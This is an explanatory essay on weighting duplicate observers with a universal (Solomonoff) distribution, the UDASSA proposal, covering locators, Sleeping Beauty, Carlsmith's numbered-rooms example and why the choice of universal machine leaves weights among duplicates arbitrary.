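# Weighting observers under a universal distribution, and why observation cannot check the weights

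## The universal distribution and the question of which observer one is

A universal distribution assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence has come in. Each hypothesis is a computer program that generates data, and longer programs get lower probabilities. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in the 1960s as a general method of prediction. Since the late 1990s, a few philosophers and computer scientists have tried to apply the same distribution to a question about observers. A large enough universe may contain many observers with exactly the same evidence, and each has to decide how probable it is that she is any particular one of them. A universal distribution gives higher probabilities to observers whose locations take fewer bits to describe. These probabilities depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as which computer one uses to measure program length. Evidence usually corrects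 badly chosen initial probabilities, but it is much less clear that it can do so here, since the observers all have the same evidence.

### Programs as hypotheses

The computer in the definition, a monotone Turing machine, reads bits (0s and 1s) from an input tape, computes on a second tape and prints bits on an output tape. It can only move forward along the output tape, so it cannot change what it has printed. That suits prediction, where the data so far are fixed and only what comes next is unknown.

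Some of these machines are universal, which means they can run any program written for any other machine. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines this by giving every machine T a code word. A universal machine that reads this code word followed by any input prints what T would have printed on that input. Definitions vary somewhat, as *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) points out, but they all require a universal machine to be able to imitate every other machine. There are infinitely many universal machines, and whoever uses the distribution has to pick one. The choice determines how long each program is.

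Now suppose that fair coin flips fill the input tape. The chance that the tape begins with one particular program p, of length |p|, is 2^(−|p|), a factor of one half for each bit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, define Solomonoff's prior M as the probability that a universal machine U, reading such a tape, prints something that starts with the string x:

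M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summing over the programs p whose output U(p) begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, which Hutter describes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* as those the machine has just finished reading when it prints the last bit of x. Without that restriction, the sum would count the same program again each time an idle bit was added to its end. As an invented example, suppose that only three minimal programs print a string, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits. The string then has probability 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16, and the shortest program contributes two thirds of it. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs contribute, but short ones still contribute most of the probability.

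The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Suppose one string of 1,000 bits is 01 repeated 500 times, and another comes from 1,000 coin flips. A program for the first needs the pattern, the number 500 and an instruction to repeat, which might take 60 bits on a convenient machine, so the string has a probability of at least 2^(−60). Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the second string will print it, because there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program that saves more than ten bits. Leike and Hutter call a string incompressible when K(x) is at least as large as its length. A typical irregular string has a probability near 2^(−1000), so the regular one is roughly 2^940 times as probable.

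This is a formal version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Complicated explanations still count, since every program that prints the data adds something to the sum. Nobody can compute M, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. Practical methods can only approximate it.

Conditioning M on observed data removes the programs that print something else and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged, so the probability of seeing y after x is M(xy)/M(x). The choice of universal machine can strongly affect beliefs in the short run, as an example from Leike and Hutter shows. They construct a prior and show that some universal machine yields it. The prior gives about half the weight to an endless run of things that are neither black nor ravens, a quarter to an endless run of black ravens, and nearly a quarter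 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The hypothesis that all ravens are black therefore starts at about 75%. Seeing a black raven rules out the run of non-ravens, which fitted the hypothesis, and leaves two runs of nearly equal weight, only one of which fits, so the probability that all ravens are black falls to about a half. Such setbacks are temporary when a computable process generates the data, because predictions from M then converge on the right ones.

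### Knowing the world but not one's place in it

The string x stands for some observer's data, but neither the definition nor a complete description of the world determines which observer's. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each would still learn something by finding out which mountain was his.

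Lewis argues that a god could know which world is his and still not know which mountain he lives on. One might object that the gods are missing a fact about which world is theirs, because there may be a twin world, alike in every quality, in which they have swapped mountains. Lewis grants the twin world for the sake of argument and supposes that a god knows he is not in it. The god's own world still has two mountains, and as far as he can tell, he could live on either.

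The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports that this predicament is commonly compared to having a map without a "you are here" arrow. It also raises a doubt about such examples. In ordinary life people nearly always have some description that fits only themselves, so a case in which all the facts leave a person lost has to be very odd, and intuitions about very odd cases may be unreliable. This is a fair worry about a theory of belief in general, but it matters less for someone reasoning about a universe that contains exact copies of herself, because she has to deal with the odd case. Lewis also gives a more ordinary example, in which an insomniac knows that he lies awake all through a certain night but at 3:49 does not know what time it is.

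A centred world is a complete description of a world together with a mark showing which inhabitant, at which time, is "me". The idea comes from W. V. Quine, who was asking what a cat wants when it wants to be on a roof. If a world contains many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, we have to specify which cat it hopes to be as well as which world it hopes for. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Nick Bostrom provides a convenient unit for the mark to pick out, the observer-moment, which is a brief stretch of one observer's life. In what follows, the relevant feature of an observer-moment is the evidence the observer holds at that time.

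Replacing worlds with centred worlds in probability theory takes a little more care than Lewis thought; he expected the theory to carry over almost unchanged. Under the standard rule for updating, a certainty is permanent, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should soon lose that certainty. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, avoid this problem by starting from a single prior over all centred worlds. On their approach, a person's beliefs at any moment should match this prior conditional on her evidence at that moment, whatever she believed earlier.

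### Dividing probability among duplicates

Duplicates are observer-moments that have exactly the same evidence but occur at different places or times. An indexical measure assigns a weight to being each observer-moment, within a world and across worlds. The prior that Dogramaci and colleagues use is an indexical measure. It gives every centre a probability, and the probability of a world is the sum of the probabilities of its centres.

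Equal weights are the obvious choice within a world, and one of Bostrom's cases makes them attractive. Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. He forgets everything almost at once, but posters in both rooms explain the set-up to him. Bostrom thinks he should always be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1, because twice as many of his observer-moments occur there. An observer-moment can last five seconds or five minutes, as long as they all last equally long. Betting gives the same answer, since if someone offered him a bet every five minutes on which room he is in, he would break even over his whole life at odds of two to one.

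Equal weights seem less reasonable when most of the duplicates are badly wrong about their surroundings. A world might contain one ordinary observer and ten hallucinating duplicates of her. Under equal weights, someone who has their evidence and is sure that this is her world should think it ten to one that she is hallucinating. Dogramaci and colleagues examine a biased alternative, in which a deceived observer gets only a fraction of the weight of an undeceived one in the same world. If that fraction is one tenth, the ordinary observer has weight 1 and the ten others have a combined weight of 1. The chance of being the ordinary one then rises from 1/11 to 1/2, although what each observer sees is unchanged.

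### Sleeping Beauty

Two well-known rules extend the weights across worlds. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one favours worlds in proportion to how many observers in them have one's evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were drawn at random from a chosen class of observers within each world.

They give different answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Adam Elga introduced to the philosophical literature in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first waking. Beauty knows all this. The puzzle is what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes.

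Her wakings are duplicates, so one can apply both rules by counting observer-moments. The tails world contains two observer-moments with her evidence, and the heads world contains one. SIA therefore doubles the weight of tails, which makes the probability of heads 1/3. Under SSA, with her wakings as the reference class, a random draw from either world is certain to produce a waking with this evidence. The evidence therefore favors neither world, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

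| Waking | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Elga argues in two steps that Beauty's probability for heads should be 1/3. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. If it is Monday, heads and tails should be equally likely, since the experimenters need not toss the coin until Monday evening. The three possible wakings therefore have equal probability. Defenders of 1/2 can answer that the coin is fair and that Beauty always knew she would wake up. But with the probabilities in the SSA column, Beauty must raise her probability for heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet.

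Peter J. Lewis, in *Credence and self-location*, describes the debate as a choice of which principle to give up: those who answer 1/3 give up or amend standard rules for how beliefs should change over time, and those who answer 1/2 give up the rule that one should match one's confidence to known chances. He tries to keep all of these principles by assigning 1/2 to "heads" and 1/3 to "heads, and it is Monday". The different numbers are surprising because Beauty knows on waking that the two statements are either both true or both false.

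SSA also doesn't specify which class of observers to use, and the probabilities it gives can depend on that choice. In Bostrom's Incubator case, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates a black-bearded and a white-bearded observer on heads, but only a black-bearded one on tails. Each observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. An observer then sees that his beard is black. If all observer-moments belong to one class, moments like his make up 1/4 of the class on heads and 1/2 on tails, so he should assign heads a probability of 1/3. If moments like his form a separate class, he should assign it 1/2. Bostrom favours splitting the class, partly to avoid the shift towards worlds with fewer observers.

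The weights given to observers within a world can change the probability of that world. Dogramaci and colleagues show this with a relative of Sleeping Beauty. On Monday there is one observer, in a green room, who dies that evening. A fair coin is then tossed, and a new observer is born. On tails, the new observer is in another green room. On heads, the new observer is in a white room under green light and is deceived about the room's colour. If heads and tails are equally likely on Monday, as Elga assumes, and the deceived observer has one tenth of the normal weight, the heads world has a total weight of 1.1 against 2 for the tails world, and the prior probability of heads is about 35%. That probability would be 1/2 if the deceived observer had full weight and 1/3, as in Elga's argument, if it had none, although the coin's physical chance of heads is the same in every case.

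Much therefore depends on the indexical measure, and a universal distribution is meant to provide a way to calculate what the rules above leave to judgement. Under the proposal called UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), the universal distribution serves as the indexical measure, and an observer-moment gets more weight the fewer bits it takes to specify. However, the number of bits depends on which universal machine someone chooses. A poor choice of prior ordinarily matters less as data come in, but duplicates have the same data by definition. This raises the question of whether any observation could correct the weights among duplicates if those weights are partly arbitrary.

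## How a universal distribution gives weight to observers

The idea of weighting observers this way came out of an email list. In January 1998 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, invited people to discuss the possibility that all possible universes exist. His invitation, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998), suggested some opening questions, including what probability one should give to each universe one might be in and whether, before observing anything, one should expect there to be infinitely many observers.

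### Dai, Finney and Christiano

A year later, in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) asked the list how to count copies of a mind. He reasoned that two computers independently running the same conscious program should contribute twice as much as one to the "measure" of that experience, the list's word for its weight. He did not know how to count a second computer that only copies the state of the first after every step.

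At this stage Dai saw the measure as a way to explain why a person is who they are. He compared it to a card game, in a passage quoted in a reply later that month. Once a player has seen her hand, the odds of the deal cannot help her play, but they help explain why she holds those cards. Similarly, a larger measure might explain why Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, is Finney and not some alien. But Dai denied that Finney could learn anything new from the premise that he was randomly selected.

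Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, used the universal distribution as a complete account of what exists. On this view there are only information objects, such as numbers, universes, observers and observer-moments, and the measure of each is the fraction of all possible programs that make a chosen universal machine output it. He added the absolute self-selection assumption, which a web version of the post, *Summary of UDASSA*, defines as the rule that one should think of one's present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments, with those of higher measure more likely to be selected. Five days later, Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, drew predictions from the theory, including that a relatively simple program should be able to express the laws of physics.

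According to Issa Rice's reconstruction on the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented the proposal in April 2011. Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, follows the physicist Max Tegmark in supposing that a thought only has to be mathematically possible for someone to experience it. He defines a probability distribution over experiences, in which an experience is exponentially less probable the more information it takes to specify the computation behind it. Christiano applies the preference for simplicity directly to experiences, whereas one would normally use it to choose a universe and then count the people in it who have one's experiences. When a commenter asked what these probabilities were for, he answered that he has preferences about what he experiences and needs a distribution to apply them to.

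Dai replied that this had been his own main approach until he gave it up. He had explained why in two 2007 posts, which he later reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. One reason was that he knew of no argument for choosing one universal machine over the others. He had also come to think that a measure could express how much someone cares about various outcomes, in which case different people could reasonably use different measures.

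The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined the proposal at length in November 2021, thinks one can separate the weighting from this metaphysics. Suppose Bob sees red, Sally sees blue, and they live in the same world. Knowing the probability of that world is not enough to work out whether to expect red or blue. Someone who uses a universal distribution to predict her own evidence therefore needs weights for being Bob and for being Sally, whether or not she thinks every possible universe exists.

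### A program for the world and a locator

To apply the distribution, one first has to turn an observer-moment into a string of bits. Rice suggests scanning a brain at one moment and encoding the scan in some standard format as a string e. Many kinds of program could print e, but the proposal relies mainly on one kind, which has two parts. The first part, U, gives the laws and starting conditions of a universe, which the machine simulates. The second part, x, is the locator. It specifies where and when to look in the simulation and how to convert what is there into the standard format, so that the machine prints e.

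If coin flips fill the input tape, the chance of getting U followed by x is 2^(−|U|) times 2^(−|x|). Adding up the pairs gives the weight of the evidence:

weight of e ≈ Σ 2^(−(|U| + |x|)), summing over the pairs (U, x) that print e.

The equality is only approximate because other kinds of programs also print e and add to the total. Suppose the universe takes 500 bits and the locator takes 300. The program then contributes 2^(−800). If a second brain in the same universe has the same evidence but needs a locator of 303 bits, its program contributes one eighth as much.

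The two brains yield the same string, so strictly speaking, the universal distribution gives a weight only to the evidence they share. Rice runs into this problem with Sleeping Beauty, whose three possible wakings all correspond to one string, so she cannot infer from the string's weight how the coin landed. To get an indexical measure, one has to assign each program's weight to the place its locator reads. In the example, an observer with this evidence should then give probability 8/9 to being the first brain and 1/9 to being the second.

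The theory would fail if it left out the length of the locator. A very short program can count upwards forever, and it will eventually print every finite string, including every possible brain scan. If each observer-moment got the program's full weight, everyone should conclude that she is probably a by-product of counting. Finney (1999), in a reply to Dai's question, explains Dai's solution, which is to include the information needed to find the mind in the output as well as the information needed to create it. The position of a 1,000-bit string in the count takes about 1,000 bits to specify, so using the counting program doesn't make the string's description any shorter. Finney applies the same reasoning to a vat of water. Somewhere in it there are molecular collisions that match the firing of his neurons, but a program that selected just those collisions would have to contain something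 like a full neural simulation.

In a lawful universe, the locator can be far shorter than the evidence. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and a brain takes up about 1.4 litres, so roughly 280 bits can pick out one brain-sized region. Another 60 or so can pick out a tenth of a second from the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. The instructions for reading the neurons would lengthen the locator, but a detailed record of a brain's state would presumably take billions of bits.

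More duplicates make the evidence more probable. If k duplicates have locators of L bits each, they contribute k × 2^(−L) in total, the same as one locator that is log₂ k bits shorter. A universe with 1,024 such duplicates thus gives their evidence the same weight as a universe with one observer whose locator is ten bits shorter.

If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the universe splits at every quantum event. Finney pointed out that the locator must then also pick out a branch, which would make it enormous because there are so many branches. A many-worlds universe would therefore add almost nothing to anyone's weight. A single universe with genuine randomness would also add almost nothing, because its program would have to include a random bit for every chance event. Finney concluded that the weight would have to come from universes in which a short program generates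 the apparent randomness, so that everything is determined in advance. Christiano hoped instead that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment in the branching universe would match the probabilities of quantum mechanics, but he had not yet done the calculation.

### Whether the shortest programs have this form

Carlsmith, who calls the locator a "claw", identifies two assumptions behind this picture. The work-tape assumption is that the shortest programs that print someone's evidence make the machine simulate a world and extract the evidence from it. The input-tape assumption is that these programs have one stretch of symbols for the world and another for the locator. A program might satisfy the work-tape assumption and still mix the two sets of instructions.

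Finney defends the work-tape assumption by arguing that a program for a universe and a program for finding someone in it can both be much smaller than a program that directly contains all the information about that person. Carlsmith compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture generated by a short formula. Giving the formula and the coordinates of a large enough region takes fewer bits than listing every pixel in it.

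This is a good reason to reject the list of pixels, but there are other alternatives. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested writing out a mental state and compressing it, which might amount to simulating some small universe that looks nothing like ours. He doubted that all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is implicit in the mental state of Socrates, and asked what would happen if one replaced Socrates with a cow. Christiano expects the universe to give the shortest description only for someone who has seen enough of it, and nobody can compute how much is enough. A physicist who remembers thousands of measurements has much more evidence that the laws of physics could compress than a cow has.

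The same commenter also objected more broadly that a preference for simplicity should favour solipsism, on which only the observer's mental state exists. The commenter reasoned that a world and a pointer to an observer together determine the observer's mental state, so the mental state can never be more complex than they are. Christiano replied that the world and the pointer may be the shortest description of the mental state. This seems right, because if the shortest program simulates a world, leaving out the world makes the description longer.

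Another commenter asked whether Christiano should expect ten heads in a row more often than one time in 1,024, since ten heads are simpler to describe than a mixed sequence. Christiano answered that the description would still have to include the whole universe and the pointer, plus extra bits to say that these ten coins landed heads. He conceded that ten heads may be slightly more probable than other sequences, but the same is true of ordinary prediction with a universal distribution.

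One can also argue for the work-tape assumption from the reliability of the method. If a universal distribution converges on the truth, and people really are observers in an external world, then it should converge on programs that simulate such a world. Carlsmith finds this close to circular, because the point at issue was whether the method leads to an external world. The argument has another gap, because the convergence theorems are about predictions, and two programs can predict the same data while working quite differently inside. The physicist Markus Müller takes the opposite approach in *Law without law* (2017). He starts from algorithmic probabilities for an observer's successive states and tries to derive the appearance of an external world without assuming one.

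Carlsmith has more doubts about the input-tape assumption. A program that encodes the world and the location together might well be shorter than one that encodes them separately. For example, a locator could use the string that describes the world again, as a set of coordinates. The place with those coordinates would then have a very short locator, although the only special thing about it is that its address matches the description of the physics.

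A standard theorem of algorithmic information theory answers much of this worry. Let U* be the shortest program for a world. The theorem relates the complexity of the world and the location x taken together to the complexity of the location for a machine that already has U*:

K(U, x) = K(U) + K(x | U*), up to a constant.

Separating the program into a world part and a locator therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits, provided that the locator can use the world part. Carlsmith's reused coordinates are a case in which K(x | U*) is very small. That fixed number depends on the machine, and each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. So even if the input-tape assumption holds in this sense, it does not determine the exact ratio between the weights of two particular duplicates.

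It is also unclear why a short locator would find an observer. To pick out someone's observations, a program seems to need concepts such as "observer", which take many bits to define in terms of physics. A quark would be much easier to specify. Finney's theory has the same difficulty, because numbers and tables are information objects too, and he admits that it seems to suggest that one might be a table or the number 3. He answers by comparing only objects of similar nature and complexity to ourselves. This is enough for dividing weight among duplicates, since programs that print the state of a quark do not print e and so are excluded. But Carlsmith complains that the theory should have predicted something simpler than an observer. He acknowledges that SIA and SSA do not explain why anyone is an observer either.

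### The numbered rooms

In Carlsmith's main example, the unequal weights are easy to calculate. God creates a million people called Joe, all with the same evidence, and puts them in white rooms numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Each Joe knows this but not which room is his. Suppose every locator consists of a fixed instruction to find the room with the following number, and then the number in binary. The Joes live in the same world and their locators share the same instruction, so their weights differ only because of the length of the number.

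Carlsmith uses a machine whose input tape has three possible symbols at each position instead of two. The third symbol can mark where a number ends. With random input, each extra symbol divides the weight by three. In binary, Room 1's number is 1 and Room 2's is 10, which is one symbol longer. If these were the only two rooms, a Joe should be 75% confident of being in Room 1 and 25% confident of being in Room 2. Room 10's number is 1010, three symbols longer than Room 1's, so Room 1 has 27 times the weight of Room 10. Room 1 has more than a billion times the weight of Room 1,000,000, whose number has 20 binary digits.

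| Room | Binary digits | Share of each room, if there are ten rooms | Share of each room, if there are infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 33.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 15% | 11.1% |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 5% | 3.7% |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The weight falls only when the room's binary number gains a digit, so Rooms 0 and 1 weigh the same, as do Rooms 2 and 3. Two Joes in Rooms 0 and 1 should therefore each be 50% confident of being in either room. If someone renumbers the rooms 1 and 2, the probabilities change to 75% and 25%, although nothing about the Joes has changed.

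The labels can also affect beliefs about a coin. Suppose that God creates one Joe in Room 0 on heads, and two Joes in Rooms 0 and 1 on tails. If the heads world and the tails world take equally long to describe, all three possible Joes have the same weight and the probability of heads is 1/3, as under SIA. If the heads room is instead labeled 1 and the tails rooms 1 and 2, the weights are in the ratio 3:3:1 and the probability of heads rises to 3/7. Rice describes another coding for Sleeping Beauty, in which one bit specifies the coin and tails needs another bit for the day, so the probability of heads is 1/2, as under SSA. UDASSA therefore has no fixed answer to the puzzle until someone specifies the locators.

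Carlsmith calls the room numbers a caricature and does not expect the shortest locators to use them. Even if they did, a universal machine would not need to spell out every digit. It could compute 1,000,000 by raising ten to the sixth power, so Room 1,000,000 would probably get more weight than most of its neighbours. The weights would then depend more on how simple each number is than on how large it is, and which numbers are simple depends on the machine and the form of the locator.

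### Sharing a finite weight among infinitely many duplicates

This calculation doesn't require the rooms to stop at a million. The total weight stays finite even if they go on forever, and a code that fails helps show why. Suppose the machine reads only 0s and 1s, and room numbers have no mark at the end. There are 2^(k−1) room numbers with k binary digits. If each had weight 2^(−k), every length would contribute 1/2, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The code also fails in practice, because when the machine has read a 1, the input so far doesn't determine whether this is the number of Room 1 or the start of 10, the number of Room 2.

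A set of codes is prefix-free if no code in it is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality states that the lengths of such codes always satisfy

Σ 2^(−|x|) ≤ 1.

The proof uses the coin flips again. Each term is the probability that a random tape begins with the code x. A tape cannot begin with two different codes from the set, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

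The locators of duplicates that follow the same U and print the same evidence e are prefix-free, because only minimal programs count. If one program began with all the bits of another and then continued, the machine would print e before reaching the end, so the longer program would not be minimal. The duplicates in a world U therefore have a total weight of at most 2^(−|U|), even if there are infinitely many of them.

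In the three-symbol example, rooms with one-, two- and three-digit numbers have total shares of 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, and the shares for all lengths add up to 1. Carlsmith uses this to compare a finite world with an infinite one. If a coin lands heads, God creates a million Joes in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates infinitely many. The rooms after the millionth have about 0.03% of the infinite world's weight. If the two worlds are equally simple, the probability of heads is therefore barely below one half, whereas under SIA a Joe would be certain of tails.

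Infinitely many duplicates cannot all have the same weight. If each had a weight w greater than zero, any group of more than 1/w of them would have a total weight above 1. If w were zero, the total would also be zero. A reply in the same thread quotes Dai using a similar argument in 1999, that if every conscious experience had the same measure, there could be only finitely many experiences. For the same reason, no more than a thousand duplicates can each have at least a thousandth of the weight, however many duplicates there are.

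One could try to avoid this with infinitesimal weights, which Carlsmith understands to have problems of their own, or by giving up the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive cases add up to the probability of the whole. With ordinary probabilities, the weights in an infinite population must be unequal, but this does not support the universal distribution in particular. Any series of weights with a finite sum would do, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with the duplicates in any order.

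### Identical people with different weights

The best argument for the proposal is probably that it can handle infinite populations, where the usual rules "fail spectacularly", according to *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*. Under SIA, an observer becomes certain that she lives in a world with infinitely many duplicates of herself, but she has no way to divide her probability among them. SSA needs the fraction of observers in her reference class who have her evidence, which is undefined when both numbers are infinite unless she adds a way of taking a limit. A universal distribution gives well-defined probabilities to worlds and to the places in them, although nobody can compute these probabilities exactly.

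UDASSA also avoids the need to count observers. As with Dai's copying computer, it is hard to say whether there are one or two observers in an example Christiano considers. A simulation of a brain runs on a computer two atoms thick, which someone slowly splits into two computers, each one atom thick. Anyone who counts whole observers has to decide when the second one appears. Christiano instead adds up the weights of descriptions. The split doubles the number of copies, but under some conditions each copy takes more information to specify, so the total weight stays the same.

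This answer makes the physical details of the computer matter. A reply to Dai from June 1999 calls his approach promising but notes that it breaks with a standard premise of computational theories of mind, that a computer's material makes no difference. Christiano counts the break as an advantage, because he had found his earlier treatment of simulations inconsistent. Finney likewise expects a miniaturised or greatly sped-up mind to have less weight, so one should be surprised to find oneself as such a mind. Both results assume that small things take more bits to locate, which is true only of some locators.

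Carlsmith mainly objects that the weights do not correspond to any difference between the people. The Joes are equally real, and their brains are exactly alike. On most accounts of the mind, experiences depend on the physical structure of the brain, so it is hard to see why the length of a binary number should make a Joe expect to be in one room more than another. Carlsmith calls the idea "soul magnetism", as if the Joes with short numbers pulled in more of the souls that God throws into the world. He does not expect that he would walk out of Room 1 three times out of four, and he would not bet on it.

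Finney felt the same difficulty in 1999. It seemed to him that mental activity is an "inner" quality and that a mind should be equally conscious whether or not noise surrounds it. But he thought that anyone who gives short programs more weight has already accepted a similar assumption. Rice gives the more everyday example of a person walking around a park. If locators measure distances from some natural centre of the universe, her weight changes as she walks, yet she does not feel any more or less real.

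A defender might answer that unequal weights are necessary in infinite populations, and Carlsmith agrees that some inequality seems required there. One could use unequal weights only in infinite populations, but Carlsmith regards such a rule as ad hoc. Under that rule, a Joe could not compare the probabilities of Rooms 1 and 2 without knowing whether the row of rooms ever ends.

Alternatively, the real inequalities might be milder than in the example, and there is a mathematical limit on how large they can be. *UDASSA*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted, states that the ratio between these weights and those of any other sampling rule has a bound that depends only on how complicated the other rule is. With a million rooms, one short program can read a 20-bit number and go to the room with that number, treating all the rooms alike. If the program takes c bits apart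 from the number, it gives every room at least 2^(−c−20) of the world's weight. Shorter locators for simple room numbers still add weight on top of this minimum, so the bound does not make the Joes' weights equal.

Carlsmith doubts that the differences would be mild in practice, since one extra symbol divides a weight by three on his machine. He also points out that milder differences would weaken one of the proposal's attractions. If Rooms 11 to 1,000,000 have almost no weight, a theory becomes hardly more probable by adding them. But if they weigh nearly as much as Room 1, a Joe should again strongly favour theories with more rooms, which many people object to in SIA.

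## Which arbitrary choices the weights depend on

How quickly the weights fall from one duplicate to the next depends on the choice of universal machine and on which locators are shortest. Nobody has settled either. The choice of machine determines which locators are shortest, but no general method can find them.

### What a different machine can change

A program for one universal machine will run on another if it has an interpreter in front of it, which is a program that makes the second machine imitate the first step by step. The length of the interpreter depends on the two machines but not on the program that follows. Call the machines P and Q, and let c be the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed to go from P to Q and back. Then for every string s,

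|K_P(s) − K_Q(s)| ≤ c,

where K_P and K_Q are Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines. This is the invariance theorem. If c is 1,000 bits and two strings have complexities of one and two billion bits, both machines agree about which string is simpler.

The theorem compares strings, and duplicates share a single string, so telling duplicates apart requires a version that applies to individual programs. Calude (2011) defines a universal machine as one on which any program for any other machine has a counterpart that prints the same output and is at most c bits longer. But the counterpart could print the same evidence by reading it from a different duplicate. An interpreter prevents this because it makes the new machine run the same simulation and read from the same place.

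Now let w_P(A) be the weight of duplicate A on machine P, which is the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs that read A. Each program for Q that reads A turns into a program for P with at most c extra bits, so

w_P(A) ≥ 2^(−c) × w_Q(A).

The same holds with the machines exchanged. Changing the machine can therefore raise or lower A's weight by a factor of at most 2^c, and likewise for another duplicate, B. But A's weight may rise while B's falls, so the ratio between them can shift by a factor of up to

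2^c × 2^c = 2^(2c).

If c is 100 bits, this is 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A 100-bit interpreter would be very short, about the length of a dozen characters of ordinary text. Even so, one machine could give A and B equal weights while another favoured A by more than 10^60 to one.

A designer could come close to this limit on purpose. Suppose that A's programs on machine P all contain a certain 100-bit string that B's programs lack. The designer could build Q so that one bit stands for the whole string and every program without this abbreviation has to begin with 100 idle bits. A's programs would then be about 100 bits shorter on Q than on P, and B's would be 100 bits longer, although neither interpreter needs to be much longer than 100 bits.

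Some comparisons survive any change of machine. If A outweighs B by a factor of 2^d on one machine, and d is greater than 2c, then A outweighs B on the other machine too. Carlsmith's numbered rooms fall far short of this threshold. Room 1 outweighs Room 1,000,000 by a factor of a little over a billion, or about 2^30, so a constant of just 16 bits would let another machine reverse the order.

The size of c depends on which machines one considers. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks whether complexity can be objective if its definition leaves the machine open. One commenter there thinks that a simple machine like Turing's is probably within a few thousand bits of the "right" one, "whatever that means". With a constant of 3,000 bits, ratios could shift by a factor of more than 10^1800. According to another comment, there is no limit to how much two languages can differ,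 because a designer could give the most basic logical operation a code a gigabyte long.

It is hard to say what makes a machine natural, so allowing only natural machines does not easily remove the arbitrariness. If a machine counts as simple when another can imitate it with a short program, its simplicity depends on which other machine is used. A commenter on Dai's post suggested averaging over all universal machines. There are infinitely many, as someone replied, so the average requires a probability distribution over machines, and the choice of distribution is just as arbitrary. Finney worried that heads might be more probable on one machine and tails on another, although the two machines could not both be right. He inferred that one particular machine must underlie everything that exists and hoped it would someday be obvious which one, though he admitted that this might sound unlikely.

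One commenter found the worry exaggerated, since nobody calls the running time of a sorting algorithm subjective just because it varies with the programming language. The analogy is good for long strings, because computer scientists mostly care how running time grows with list length, which a constant factor does not affect. But the locators of two duplicates may differ by only two or three bits, in which case the constant can decide which duplicate weighs more. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) mentions another common response, that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but whether this helps with duplicates is a separate question.

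### Four kinds of locator

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they would still not know its shortest locators. Anyone can show that a short locator exists by writing it down, but proving that it is the shortest means ruling out every shorter program, including programs that have run for a long time without printing anything. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for any reliable system of axioms, there is a length L such that nobody can use the axioms to prove, of any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L.

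In practice, people imagine a kind of locator and reason about its length. The simplest kind gives coordinates in space and time, which makes an observer's weight depend on her volume. Suppose a universe consists of 2^300 cells of equal size, each specified by a 300-bit locator, and the machine can print an observer's evidence from the locator of any cell inside her. An observer who fills 2,000 cells then has 2,000 locators and twice the weight of one who fills 1,000. This dependence on volume fits a rule that Finney took from Dai, under which a universe adds to an observer-moment's weight in proportion to the share of the universe's resources that the observer-moment uses.

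Coordinates also need a starting point. If they get longer with distance from that point, nearby duplicates get more weight than distant ones. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that coordinates have no physical meaning, so choosing them adds something arbitrary to the program. He also asked whether copies near a landmark would get more weight, so that a person whose many copies were scattered across the universe should expect to wake up near a supermassive black hole. Christiano replied that the theory predicts many artefacts of this sort. He did not think black holes would matter much, because it takes some effort to specify what one is, but he thought very easily specified landmarks would.

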